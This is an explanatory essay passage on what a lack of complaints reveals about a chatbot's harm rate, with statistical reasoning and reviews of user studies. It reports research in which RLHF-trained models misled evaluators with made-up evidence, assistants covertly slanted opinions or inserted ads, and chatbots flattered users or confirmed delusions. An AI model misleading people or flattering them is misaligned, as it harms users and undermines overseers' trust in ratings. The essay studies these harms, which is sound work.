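At the higher rate, the chatbot would have harmed about 100 people, and we would expect 0.5 complaints. The probability of receiving none is e^(−0.5), or 0.607. At the lower rate, it would have harmed about one person, and the probability of receiving no complaints is e^(−0.005), or 0.995. The ratio of these probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.995/0.607, or about 1.6 in favour of the lower rate.

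We update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. Even odds become 1.64 to 1, so the probability of the lower rate rises from 50 to 62 per cent. A sceptic who gave the lower rate a 10 per cent chance should now give it about 15 per cent. A year without complaints does not change either probability much, even though one harm rate is a hundred times the other.

If everyone harmed had complained, the higher rate would have produced about 100 complaints. Receiving none would have ruled out that rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 10^43 in favor of the lower one.

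When the evidence is this weak, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues show that this can be a problem even for the contrast agent, where doctors could watch every patient. They tried several starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the risk (the value it had a 95 per cent chance of being below) ranged from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. They then tried a belief based on experience, which had the old agent's risk as its average and a 95 per cent chance that the new agent was less than five times as risky. With this belief, the upper limit was 0.11 per cent. They recommend using such information openly. A developer could do the same, perhaps citing tests from before release, but would then have to defend those tests, because most of the confidence would come from them.

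Winkler and colleagues also argue against choosing pessimistic numbers to be on the safe side. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. With that bound as the actual rate, Casey's chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent. With an average rate that took account of expert opinion, it was 5.3 per cent, so the pessimistic assumption about the test had made the disorder look less likely.

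Similarly, a hospital that uses the bound of 600 per million as the harm rate of its present chatbot will find that almost any replacement looks like an improvement. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining such bounds with other probabilities compounds the pessimism. If a developer picks a cautiously low value for each of p_n, p_a and p_r and then applies the rule of three, the result will be much more cautious than the 95 per cent label suggests.

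### Complaints measure only the product of h and d

The probability of silence depends on h and d only through their product. The bound on h therefore depends heavily on a number that the complaint record cannot supply. For a million conversations without a complaint, it varies as follows:

| Detection probability (d) | 95% upper bound on harms per million conversations |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 30 |
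| 0.005 | 600 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.000003 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the record is compatible with harm in every conversation.

Collecting more complaint data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one chatbot causes 500 harms per million conversations and has a d of 0.005, while another causes 5 per million and has a d of 0.5. We would expect 2.5 complaints per million conversations about each, and any number of complaints is almost exactly as probable for one as for the other. Statisticians say that h and d are *not identifiable* from such data. Ten times as many conversations would give a more precise estimate of hd, but we would know no more about how to divide it between h and d.

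The same is true when people do complain. If the developer receives 40 complaints in a million conversations, there may have been 40 harms and people reported all of them, or 8,000 harms and people reported one in 200.

Trends are ambiguous too. Suppose complaints fall from 40 to 20 after an update. The update may have halved the number of wrong answers, or it may have moved the "report a problem" button into a menu, which halved p_r, or made the wrong answers sound more convincing, which halved p_n. The developer can't tell which happened from the complaints alone. It needs other evidence, such as an independent count in which pharmacists check a random sample of conversations.

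### Doubt that more use cannot remove

The calculations so far treat d as known. With d fixed at 0.005, enough conversations without a complaint would make a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 very hard to believe. But the developer might suspect that nobody could notice the harm. Perhaps the combinations that the chatbot wrongly approves damage the kidneys so slowly that no patient connects the damage to the combination. In that case d is zero, and nobody will complain however many people the chatbot harms.

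Let π be the probability that nobody could notice this kind of harm. (It has nothing to do with circles.) If the chatbot is harmful, the probability of silence is now

π + (1 − π)e^(−Nhd)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. The probability that a harmful chatbot produces no complaints is therefore always at least π. For a safe chatbot, that probability is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety can never exceed 1/π.

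If π is 0.2, the ratio cannot exceed 5. Someone who starts with even odds can then become at most 83 per cent confident that the chatbot is safe, however many conversations it has had. To reach 95 per cent, she would need a ratio of 19, which is possible only if π is below about 0.05.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, reach the same kind of limit in a search for alien space probes. If we start with even odds that there is a probe on the Moon and then find nothing, the probability that there is no probe becomes

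1/(1 + the probability of finding nothing if a probe is there)

If a survey sharp enough to show a probe covers half the Moon and finds none, the probability that there are no probes there rises from one half to about two thirds. The probes in question are between one and ten metres across, and if the images are too coarse to show something that small, the probability stays at one half however much of the Moon they cover. In the chatbot example, a harmful system has at least a 0.2 probability of drawing no complaints, and 1/(1 + 0.2) gives the same 83 per cent as before.

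The limit can matter even when π is tiny. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) discusses a computer test for whether a large number is prime. Each round of the test catches a non-prime at least three quarters of the time, so the chance of missing one after k rounds should be no more than 1 in 4^k. But a memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. Security engineers want a far lower error rate, which extra rounds can't achieve because a corrupted program would pass the number every time.

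The developer's two hypotheses complicate the calculation because even the lower harm rate isn't zero. The table below compares the two rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, as the complaint-free record grows longer. It assumes that the harm is equally likely to be unnoticeable at both rates.

| Conversations without a complaint | Likelihood ratio for the lower rate if d is certainly 0.005 | Likelihood ratio if π = 0.2 | Probability of the lower rate, from even odds, if π = 0.2 |
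|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 1.6 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 10 million | 141 | 4.7 | 82% |
| 100 million | 3 × 10^21 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 1 billion | 10^215 | 1.03 | 51% |

With π at 0.2, confidence in the lower rate rises at first as the complaint-free record grows, then falls almost all the way back. Even a chatbot with the lower rate would harm about 1,000 people in a billion conversations, and if d were 0.005, about five of them would complain. If nobody does, the most likely explanation is that people can't notice this harm, whichever rate is correct. By then the probability that the harm is unnoticeable has risen from 20 per cent to about 99 per cent, so the silence provides almost no evidence about the harm rate.

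### When a channel is too quiet

Gunn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in police identity parades, where witnesses try to pick the culprit from a line of people. They used an experiment in which witnesses picked the culprit 52 per cent of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time. If every parade were well run, each extra witness who picked the suspect would make guilt more likely. But suppose one parade in a hundred is so badly run that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the odds of guilt were even beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make us 95 per cent sure that he is guilty. After the first few, each further identification makes a badly run parade more likely and guilt less likely.

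"Too good to be true: when overwhelming evidence fails to convince" describes a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty. The paper's calculations suggest that the rule had a sound statistical basis, since unanimity among 23 judges may be a sign that something has gone wrong with the trial.

A complete absence of complaints can also be a sign that the complaint channel is broken. Most channels receive some unfounded complaints, because people misread an answer or blame the chatbot for an illness that had another cause. Suppose the medicines chatbot normally attracts about ten of these a year. If the complaint form works, the chance of a year without any is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Suppose also that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the form had been broken all year, perhaps because someone mistyped the address it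 sends messages to. After a year with no complaints, the probability that the form is broken is about 96 per cent.

Astone and D'Agostini give a more everyday example. If a thermometer in a comfortable room shows 21.7°C, we learn something about the temperature, but if it shows 2.5°C, we learn that the thermometer isn't working.

An inbox with ten unfounded complaints is therefore better evidence of safety than an empty one. If the usual ten unfounded complaints arrive and no well-founded ones do, the developer knows that the form works, and the likelihood ratio for the lower harm rate is 1.6, as before. If no complaints arrive, the ratio falls to about 1.02. This assumes that the staff can tell which complaints are unfounded, and a company that wants a clean record has a reason to classify too many as unfounded.

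A developer can also check the form by sending a test complaint, as the New York auditors did when they called the city's hotline. A test message or a stream of mistaken complaints helps to rule out a broken form, but neither shows that people can notice the harm in question, and neither changes π.

### Uneven harms and late reports

The formula treats all conversations and all harms alike, but some harms are easier to notice than others, and some people are more likely to complain. These differences can change the answer a great deal.

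Someone who surveys everyone who was harmed and multiplies the average p_n, p_a and p_r can get the wrong value of d, because p_a and p_r should describe only the people who got through the step before. Suppose that half of the chatbot's users have medical training, that both groups have the same number of conversations, and that harms are equally common in both:

| | p_n | p_a | p_r | d | 95% upper bound on harms per million conversations |
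|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained users | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.029 | 206 |
| Other users | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 150,000 |
| Average of the two groups | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0146 | 205 |

The averages of p_n, p_a and p_r are the same as in the original example, and their product is 0.005. The true overall d is almost three times as high, because the people who are more likely to notice the harm are also more likely to trace and report it. If the people who noticed were instead less likely to complain, perhaps because they could correct the mistake themselves, the true d would be lower than the product.

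The higher d lowers the overall bound from 600 per million to 205, assuming that harms are equally common among trained users and other users. But almost all of the expected complaints come from trained users, so their silence is very weak evidence about anyone else. If we drop that assumption, the record is consistent with the chatbot harming other users in up to 15 per cent of their conversations.

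Adding a second way to catch harms may help less than expected for a similar reason. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Butler and Finelli calculated how this could affect a system that runs three versions of a program every second and fails when at least two of them do. If each version makes one error in a million runs and the errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

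The people who look for harms can also miss the same ones. Suppose half of the chatbot's mistakes are obvious and half are subtle, and users and hired reviewers each catch all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Each group misses half of the mistakes. If their misses were independent, the two groups together would miss only a quarter, but they still miss half because both miss the subtle ones.

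Harms may also cluster in a few people. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chatbot causes 100 harms in a year. The formula assumes that each harm has a separate chance of producing a complaint, which gives a 61 per cent chance of silence. But the 100 harms might all happen to ten people who keep asking about the same medicines and getting the same wrong answer. If each person has a single 0.005 chance of ever complaining, the probability of silence is 0.995^10, or about 95 per cent, and the likelihood ratio for the lower harm rate falls from 1.6 to about 1.05. Someone who is ill ten times is more likely to work out why than someone who is ill once, so the true ratio is probably between these two. Still, a million conversations without a complaint provide less evidence if they come from 10,000 people than if they come from a million.

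Some complaints may not have arrived yet. Suppose people take at least six months to complain about this harm, because the illness develops slowly. Only conversations more than six months old can then have produced a complaint, and the faster the chatbot's use grows, the smaller their share of the record. If 800,000 of the year's million conversations took place in the last six months, only 200,000 count towards N, and the bound rises from 600 per million to at least 3,000.

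### Software that has never failed

Software engineers have argued about records like this for decades, mostly because of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

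"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines what we can conclude from a period of perfect operation. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and we had no view about its reliability beforehand, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, we would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. With strong earlier evidence, a shorter test could be enough. But in the paper's example, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without a failure would have to almost believe the program was that reliable before the test began.

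The same rule gives the chatbot a 50:50 chance of going another million conversations without a complaint about this harm. But the rule forecasts only complaints. Its starting assumption implies an average of one complaint in the next million conversations, which, with d = 0.005, means an average of 200 people harmed.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see a single failure in a program that fails once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A popular chatbot, by contrast, may have millions of conversations in a week, but its developer usually doesn't know which of them went wrong.

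This difference matters if anyone applies the engineers' standards to a chatbot. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an annex to IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that sets out how much failure-free use existing software needs in order to qualify. If the chatbot's developer counted a million complaint-free conversations as a million failure-free ones, it would overstate its evidence by a factor of 200.

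Engineers have also run into the problem of unseen failures. Butler and Finelli called their estimates of testing time very optimistic, because someone also has to work out whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about twenty years after their original paper. They thought that because faster computers could simulate far more testing, other doubts had become more important, such as whether engineers could trust the *test oracle*, which is whatever decides if an output is right or wrong. If the oracle can't recognise a certain kind of failure, running more tests won't reveal it. In a complaint record the users are the oracle, and π is the probability that none of them could recognise the harm.

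Their original paper describes another difficulty with programs that engineers repair as faults appear. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. In one set of test data, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

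A developer that repairs its chatbot in response to complaints removes faults in order of the complaints they cause (hd) instead of the harm they do (h). The faults that survive are either rare or hard to notice. After a few years, the complaints may stop even though the chatbot still does a lot of harm, because the developer has fixed only the faults that people could see. A complaint-free record after such repairs is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same record from a chatbot that nobody has repaired.

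Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider attaching probabilities to software faults a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. The objection has some force here, because d = 0.005 is an invented number and using it in a calculation can make it look like a measurement. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that people who disagree about a system's safety need some way to compare their reasons.

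Littlewood and Strigini also object that other writers have credited them with a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be. They meant to show that the limit depends on the available evidence, so better evidence can shift it. Better evidence can also shift the limit on what a complaint record shows. If the developer persuaded one in ten of the people who blame the chatbot to complain, instead of one in twenty, a million conversations without a complaint would give a bound of 300 harms per million. At the old complaint rate, the same bound would have needed two million conversations.

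## Experiments on whether users notice harm and trace it to the AI

The medicines chatbot's detection probability of 0.005 was invented, but experiments can supply real numbers for part of it. Researchers show people wrong answers or deliberately slanted writing suggestions and count how many people object. Because the researchers know where the faults are, they can also count the ones people miss, which is impossible from a complaint record.

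Most of these experiments measure the noticing probability, p_n. They reveal less about the attribution probability, p_a, usually because participants know from the start that they are dealing with an AI.

### Wrong answers that look right

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is convincing but wrong, the training rewards both.

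In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. They hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing website Upwork. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and the model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Evaluators did not know which arguments came from the model before RLHF and which came from the model after it.

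On questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of its answers before the training and 65 per cent after. When the researchers instead trained the model on preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots, the figure rose from 47 to 70 per cent. p_n therefore fell from 0.59 to 0.35 with the first kind of training and from 0.53 to 0.30 with the second, while the model's accuracy barely improved.

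After RLHF, the evaluators rejected only about a third of the wrong answers, whereas tossing a coin would have rejected half. Before the training, the model often contradicted itself, for example by arguing for one answer at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

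In a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent after RLHF, although they spent slightly longer on each program. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so the students relied more on testing. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the student wrote but only 27 per cent of a much more thorough set. The one written before RLHF passed 58 per cent of the thorough set, but programs like it often failed the student's first test.

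Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correctness instead of approval. Those models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the approval signal caused the misleading behavior. The programming result is a little less direct because the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests instead.

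A developer that trains a chatbot on approval could therefore reduce complaints without reducing harm. If p_n falls from 0.59 to 0.35 while the error rate, p_a and p_r stay the same, complaints fall by about 41 per cent. The developer would probably see this as an improvement, especially if users' ratings had also risen.

### Insecure code and inaccurate medical advice

People who use an AI to do a job may have less reason to look for mistakes than people who are paid to find them. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 programmers, most of them students, computer security tasks. An assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, was available to 33 of them, and the other 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the internet.

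One task was to write code that adds a student's name and age to a database. In the assisted group, 36 per cent wrote code that an attacker could exploit by typing a database command where the name should go, compared with 7 per cent of the unassisted group. On a task about encrypting messages, 21 per cent of the assisted group wrote fully secure code, compared with 43 per cent of the unassisted group. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, and the results for the fifth were mixed. Yet on all five, the assisted group rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the unassisted group did.

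These ratings show that the assisted programmers were overconfident, but they don't measure what proportion of the flaws anyone noticed. The sample was also small. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and the number of comparisons, none of the differences in security between the groups remained statistically significant. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues that found a smaller effect. Programmers who used an assistant to write C code produced only 10 per cent more security bugs than those who didn't.

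Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, come closer to measuring how likely people are to notice bad medical advice. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 questions that doctors had answered on a health website. Four doctors checked the AI's answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with answers and said whether each answer was valid, without knowing who had written it.

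Participants judged 95 per cent of the accurate AI answers valid, 87 per cent of the inaccurate ones, and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. They were therefore more likely to reject a doctor's answer than an inaccurate AI answer. When they imagined being the patient, they were about as inclined to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice.

Even 13 per cent may be too high an estimate of p_n, because participants also rejected 5 per cent of the accurate AI answers. Suppose that people who notice nothing wrong reject 5 per cent of answers anyway, perhaps because they dislike the tone. Then

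0.13 = p_n + 0.05 × (1 − p_n),

which gives a p_n of about 0.08. On the other hand, the researchers labelled an answer inaccurate if most of the doctors said "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate. Some of those answers may have been only doubtful, and participants who accepted them were not necessarily wrong.

If we replace the invented 0.2 for the medicines chatbot with 0.08 and keep the other two factors the same, the upper bound after a year without complaints rises from 600 harms per million conversations to 1,500. This is probably too pessimistic for people who take the medicines and then feel ill, because the illness gives them a clue that participants in the experiment did not have.

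### Influence that people don't feel

A writing assistant can influence someone's opinions without telling her anything false, so checking the facts would not reveal the influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

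The assistant affected what people wrote and the beliefs they reported. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

The researchers then asked participants whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Independent judges thought that 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the side it had been told to support. But only 10 per cent of participants who shared the assistant's view said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. The question isn't ideal, since someone who found a suggestion one-sided but reasonable might not know how to answer.

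People who agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions. If a real product had this slant, most complaints would probably come from people who disagreed with it, and the company might dismiss those complaints as partisan.

Participants also said whether the assistant had changed their thinking or argument. About 34 per cent of those who shared its view said it had, as did about 20 per cent of those who didn't. These figures can't be treated as attribution probabilities, because we don't know whether the people who reported an influence were the ones the assistant had influenced. No participant could know what she would have written without the assistant, and the researchers could detect the effect only by comparing groups, so even a very attentive user might have nothing specific to complain about.

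Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), it involved 2,582 people and covered more contentious subjects, including the death penalty, fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. In one of the two experiments, the researchers recorded participants' opinions before and after the writing task, which Jakesch's first study had not done. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most people thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

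Folhapress also reports that 31 per cent of participants in one experiment and 35 per cent in the other rejected the suggestions. These figures don't measure how likely people are to notice harm either, because a person may reject a suggestion only because she prefers her own words. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations".

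People do notice some changes to their writing. In a user study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), people who relied heavily on a language model were more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. Extensive use also led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side on the question. A writer may notice that a paragraph doesn't sound like her without noticing that its argument has changed. In a separate experiment, models asked to correct only the grammar of existing essays still changed the meaning significantly, and someone who asks for grammar corrections has little reason to check for that.

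People can also miss advertising in a chatbot's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment with 179 people in which a chatbot worked personalised ads into its answers. Even when the chatbot disclosed the advertising, 49 per cent of participants noticed no ads. Participants generally noticed the product mentions but did not necessarily recognise them as advertising. Without a disclosure, they found the answers with ads more credible and helpful than those without.

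### Harmful advice that people prefer

Users may like the behavior that harms them, as with a *sycophantic* chatbot, which flatters them and takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

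The sycophantic model's responses less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or considered that person's point of view. Yet participants often called such models "objective", "fair" or "honest", according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. A company that looked at its users' ratings would see this harm as a success.

Willingness to repair a conflict is only a stated intention, and sometimes the user is right not to apologise. But if the advice prolongs a quarrel, it also harms the other person, who may never have used the chatbot. For example, a man may notice that his sister has stopped calling him, but he is unlikely to know that a chatbot told her she was right.

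### Tracing the harm, and whether labels help

In most of these experiments, participants almost certainly knew that an AI was involved, so we can't conclude that p_a is close to 1 in ordinary life. Someone who becomes ill three weeks after following a chatbot's advice has to remember the advice and connect it with the illness, and none of these experiments tested whether people do that.

In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues tested whether people could recognise AI-written medical advice. The 98 participants read unlabelled answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right about half the time, roughly what they would have achieved by chance. They were fairly confident in their guesses, and about as confident when wrong as when right.

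This matters to patients whose clinic uses software to reply to their messages, as several American health systems had begun to do. If patients guess at random, half of those who receive a bad reply will blame the software, whether the software or a doctor wrote it. The clinic then couldn't infer from a complaint about "the AI" who wrote the reply. In practice, p_a might be well below a half, because nobody asks patients to guess and many will assume that a person wrote to them.

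People who distrust AI may be no better at recognising AI-written text. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports an experiment in which participants tried to identify such texts, some with feedback and some without. Their attitudes towards AI had no consistent relationship with how well they did, so a company can't count on its most sceptical customers to notice when a text is AI-written.

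Tracing insecure code to its source took expert work. Two researchers on Perry and colleagues' team watched recordings of participants' screens to decide whether each mistake came from the AI, the internet or the programmer. A person whose data leaks because of such a mistake has no recording to check and may not even know which company wrote the program.

Telling people that an answer came from an AI may not help them notice that it is wrong. Shekar and colleagues showed participants answers written by an AI. They told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI had, and others that a doctor had written them with an AI's help. People trusted the accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in the inaccurate ones.

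About half of the people who read the advertising disclosure were still unaware of any ads. The Transmitter reports that in the follow-up study of slanted writing assistants, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards changed the assistant's influence. These results give little reason to expect that a notice like the one New York requires for hiring software would raise p_n, even if it raised p_a.

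### What the experiments measured

The table below lists the noticing rates. They measure several different things: rejecting an answer, calling a suggestion unbalanced and spotting an advertisement.

| Kind of harm | Source | Share who noticed | Evidence about attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a passage, before RLHF | Wen and colleagues | 53–59% | None; evaluators knew a model had answered |
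| Wrong answer about a passage, after RLHF | Wen and colleagues | 30–35% | None; evaluators knew a model had answered |
| Faulty program, before RLHF | Wen and colleagues | 70% | None; evaluators knew a model had written it |
| Faulty program, after RLHF | Wen and colleagues | 52% | None; evaluators knew a model had written it |
| Insecure code | Perry and colleagues | No figure; assisted programmers were overconfident | Researchers traced mistakes from recordings |
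| Inaccurate medical answer | Shekar and colleagues | 13%, or about 8% after adjustment | About 50% identified the source, no better than chance |
| Slanted suggestions that match the user's view | Jakesch and colleagues | 10% | 34% thought the assistant had influenced them |
| Slanted suggestions that oppose the user's view | Jakesch and colleagues | 30% | About 20% thought the assistant had influenced them |
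| Advertisements in answers, with a disclosure | *Ads that Talk Back* | 51% | Some saw products but did not think of them as ads |
| Sycophantic advice | *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | No figure; users preferred it | No figure |

Even without values for p_a and p_r, a noticing rate limits what an absence of complaints can show, because d can't be larger than p_n. Suppose 10 per cent of the people who share a writing assistant's views would notice its slant. Even if everyone who noticed complained, the upper bound on the harm rate for this group would be 30/N, ten times the bound from the rule of three.

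A number from one row may not apply to a different product. The difference between 10 and 30 per cent in the writing experiment came from the users' opinions alone, with the same assistant and the same question.

### Would people notice more outside the laboratory?

In some ways, the experiments made problems easier to notice than they usually are. Wen and colleagues paid people to look for mistakes and gave them the passage that contained the answer. Jakesch and colleagues asked directly whether the suggestions were balanced, which someone writing a post at home may never think to ask. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes the replies hard for them to check.

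In other ways, the experiments made noticing harder. Three minutes is little time to check an answer against a long passage, and someone with her own money or health at stake might spend an hour on it. The participants in the medical study judged answers to strangers' questions, so they may have cared less than real patients, who also know more about their own symptoms and history.

The experiments also ended before any consequences could appear. A programmer who accepts faulty code may discover the fault later, when the program crashes. The noticing probability in the complaint chain includes such later discoveries, so it could be much higher than the table suggests for harms with obvious consequences. For harms without obvious consequences, such as a gradual change in someone's political opinions, the laboratory figures may well be too high.

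Some evidence suggests that experience helps users notice harm. On the encryption task, participants with a background in security copied 9 per cent of the assistant's outputs into their own code, while the others copied 22 per cent. On the database task, the figures were 7 and 25 per cent, but on a third task the two groups hardly differed. Participants who wrote secure code also tended to trust the assistant less. In an industry survey cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, 56 per cent of software professionals said that insecure suggestions from AI assistants were common, so many had evidently noticed some. Users also noticed the fault in ChatGPT's April 2025 update without researchers prompting them.

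The age of the models is another reason for caution. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, Codex and the small models that Wen and colleagues trained, and they make fewer mistakes of the kinds these experiments used. That lowers the harm rate, h, but p_n concerns only the mistakes that remain. Those may be harder to spot, because the obvious ones are gone and people may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

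Repeated use doesn't necessarily teach people to resist a biased system. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad. Working alone, they began with a small bias, which disappeared with practice. They then did 300 more rounds in which they saw a biased AI's answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. Practice probably helps most when people find out they were wrong, as a programmer does when a program crashes. A rejected job applicant usually gets no such feedback, even after many applications.

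## Independent counts of harm compared with complaints

The experiments show how many faults people miss when a researcher has planted them. To learn how much harm goes unreported in ordinary use, we need an *independent count*, a measure of harm that does not rely on complaints. It might come from medical records, a sample of conversations or data that a machine sends back automatically. Comparing that count with the complaints or ratings people submitted gives some idea of what went unreported.

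### A million and a half conversations with Claude

The AI company Anthropic has both kinds of record for its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as a conversation making someone's beliefs less accurate, or leading her to judgements or actions that don't fit her values. For example, a woman who asks Claude about a quarrel with her partner might end up with a false belief about him, or send him a message she would never have written herself.

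A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether the conversation could disempower the person. They called the potential for "reality distortion" severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In some of these conversations, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

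To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded those that had little to do with the subject, such as requests for help with code. That left 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four covered circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as a user in crisis.

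Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of all the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the equivalent rates at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These proportions are small, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

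The rates depend on how well Opus rated the conversations. To check, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74.29 per cent of the time and came within one level 96.29 per cent of the time. The second figure is only limited reassurance, because the scales have four levels and it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 245 conversations have moderate potential for reality distortion, about five times as many as have severe potential. If Opus had rated one in twenty moderate cases as severe by mistake, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the severe cases.

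Haiku's screening probably made the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 11.7 per cent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in rating the conversations.

The rates also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, a topic that appeared in about 40 per cent of all conversations. Programming sessions therefore don't belong in N when the harm is bad personal advice.

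### Signs that distortion took effect

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (0.016 to 0.021). In this sample, that is about 720 and 270 conversations, respectively.

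In the first group, people seemed to have adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had supported. Some then ended relationships, filed documents or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most kept their beliefs. In the second group, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

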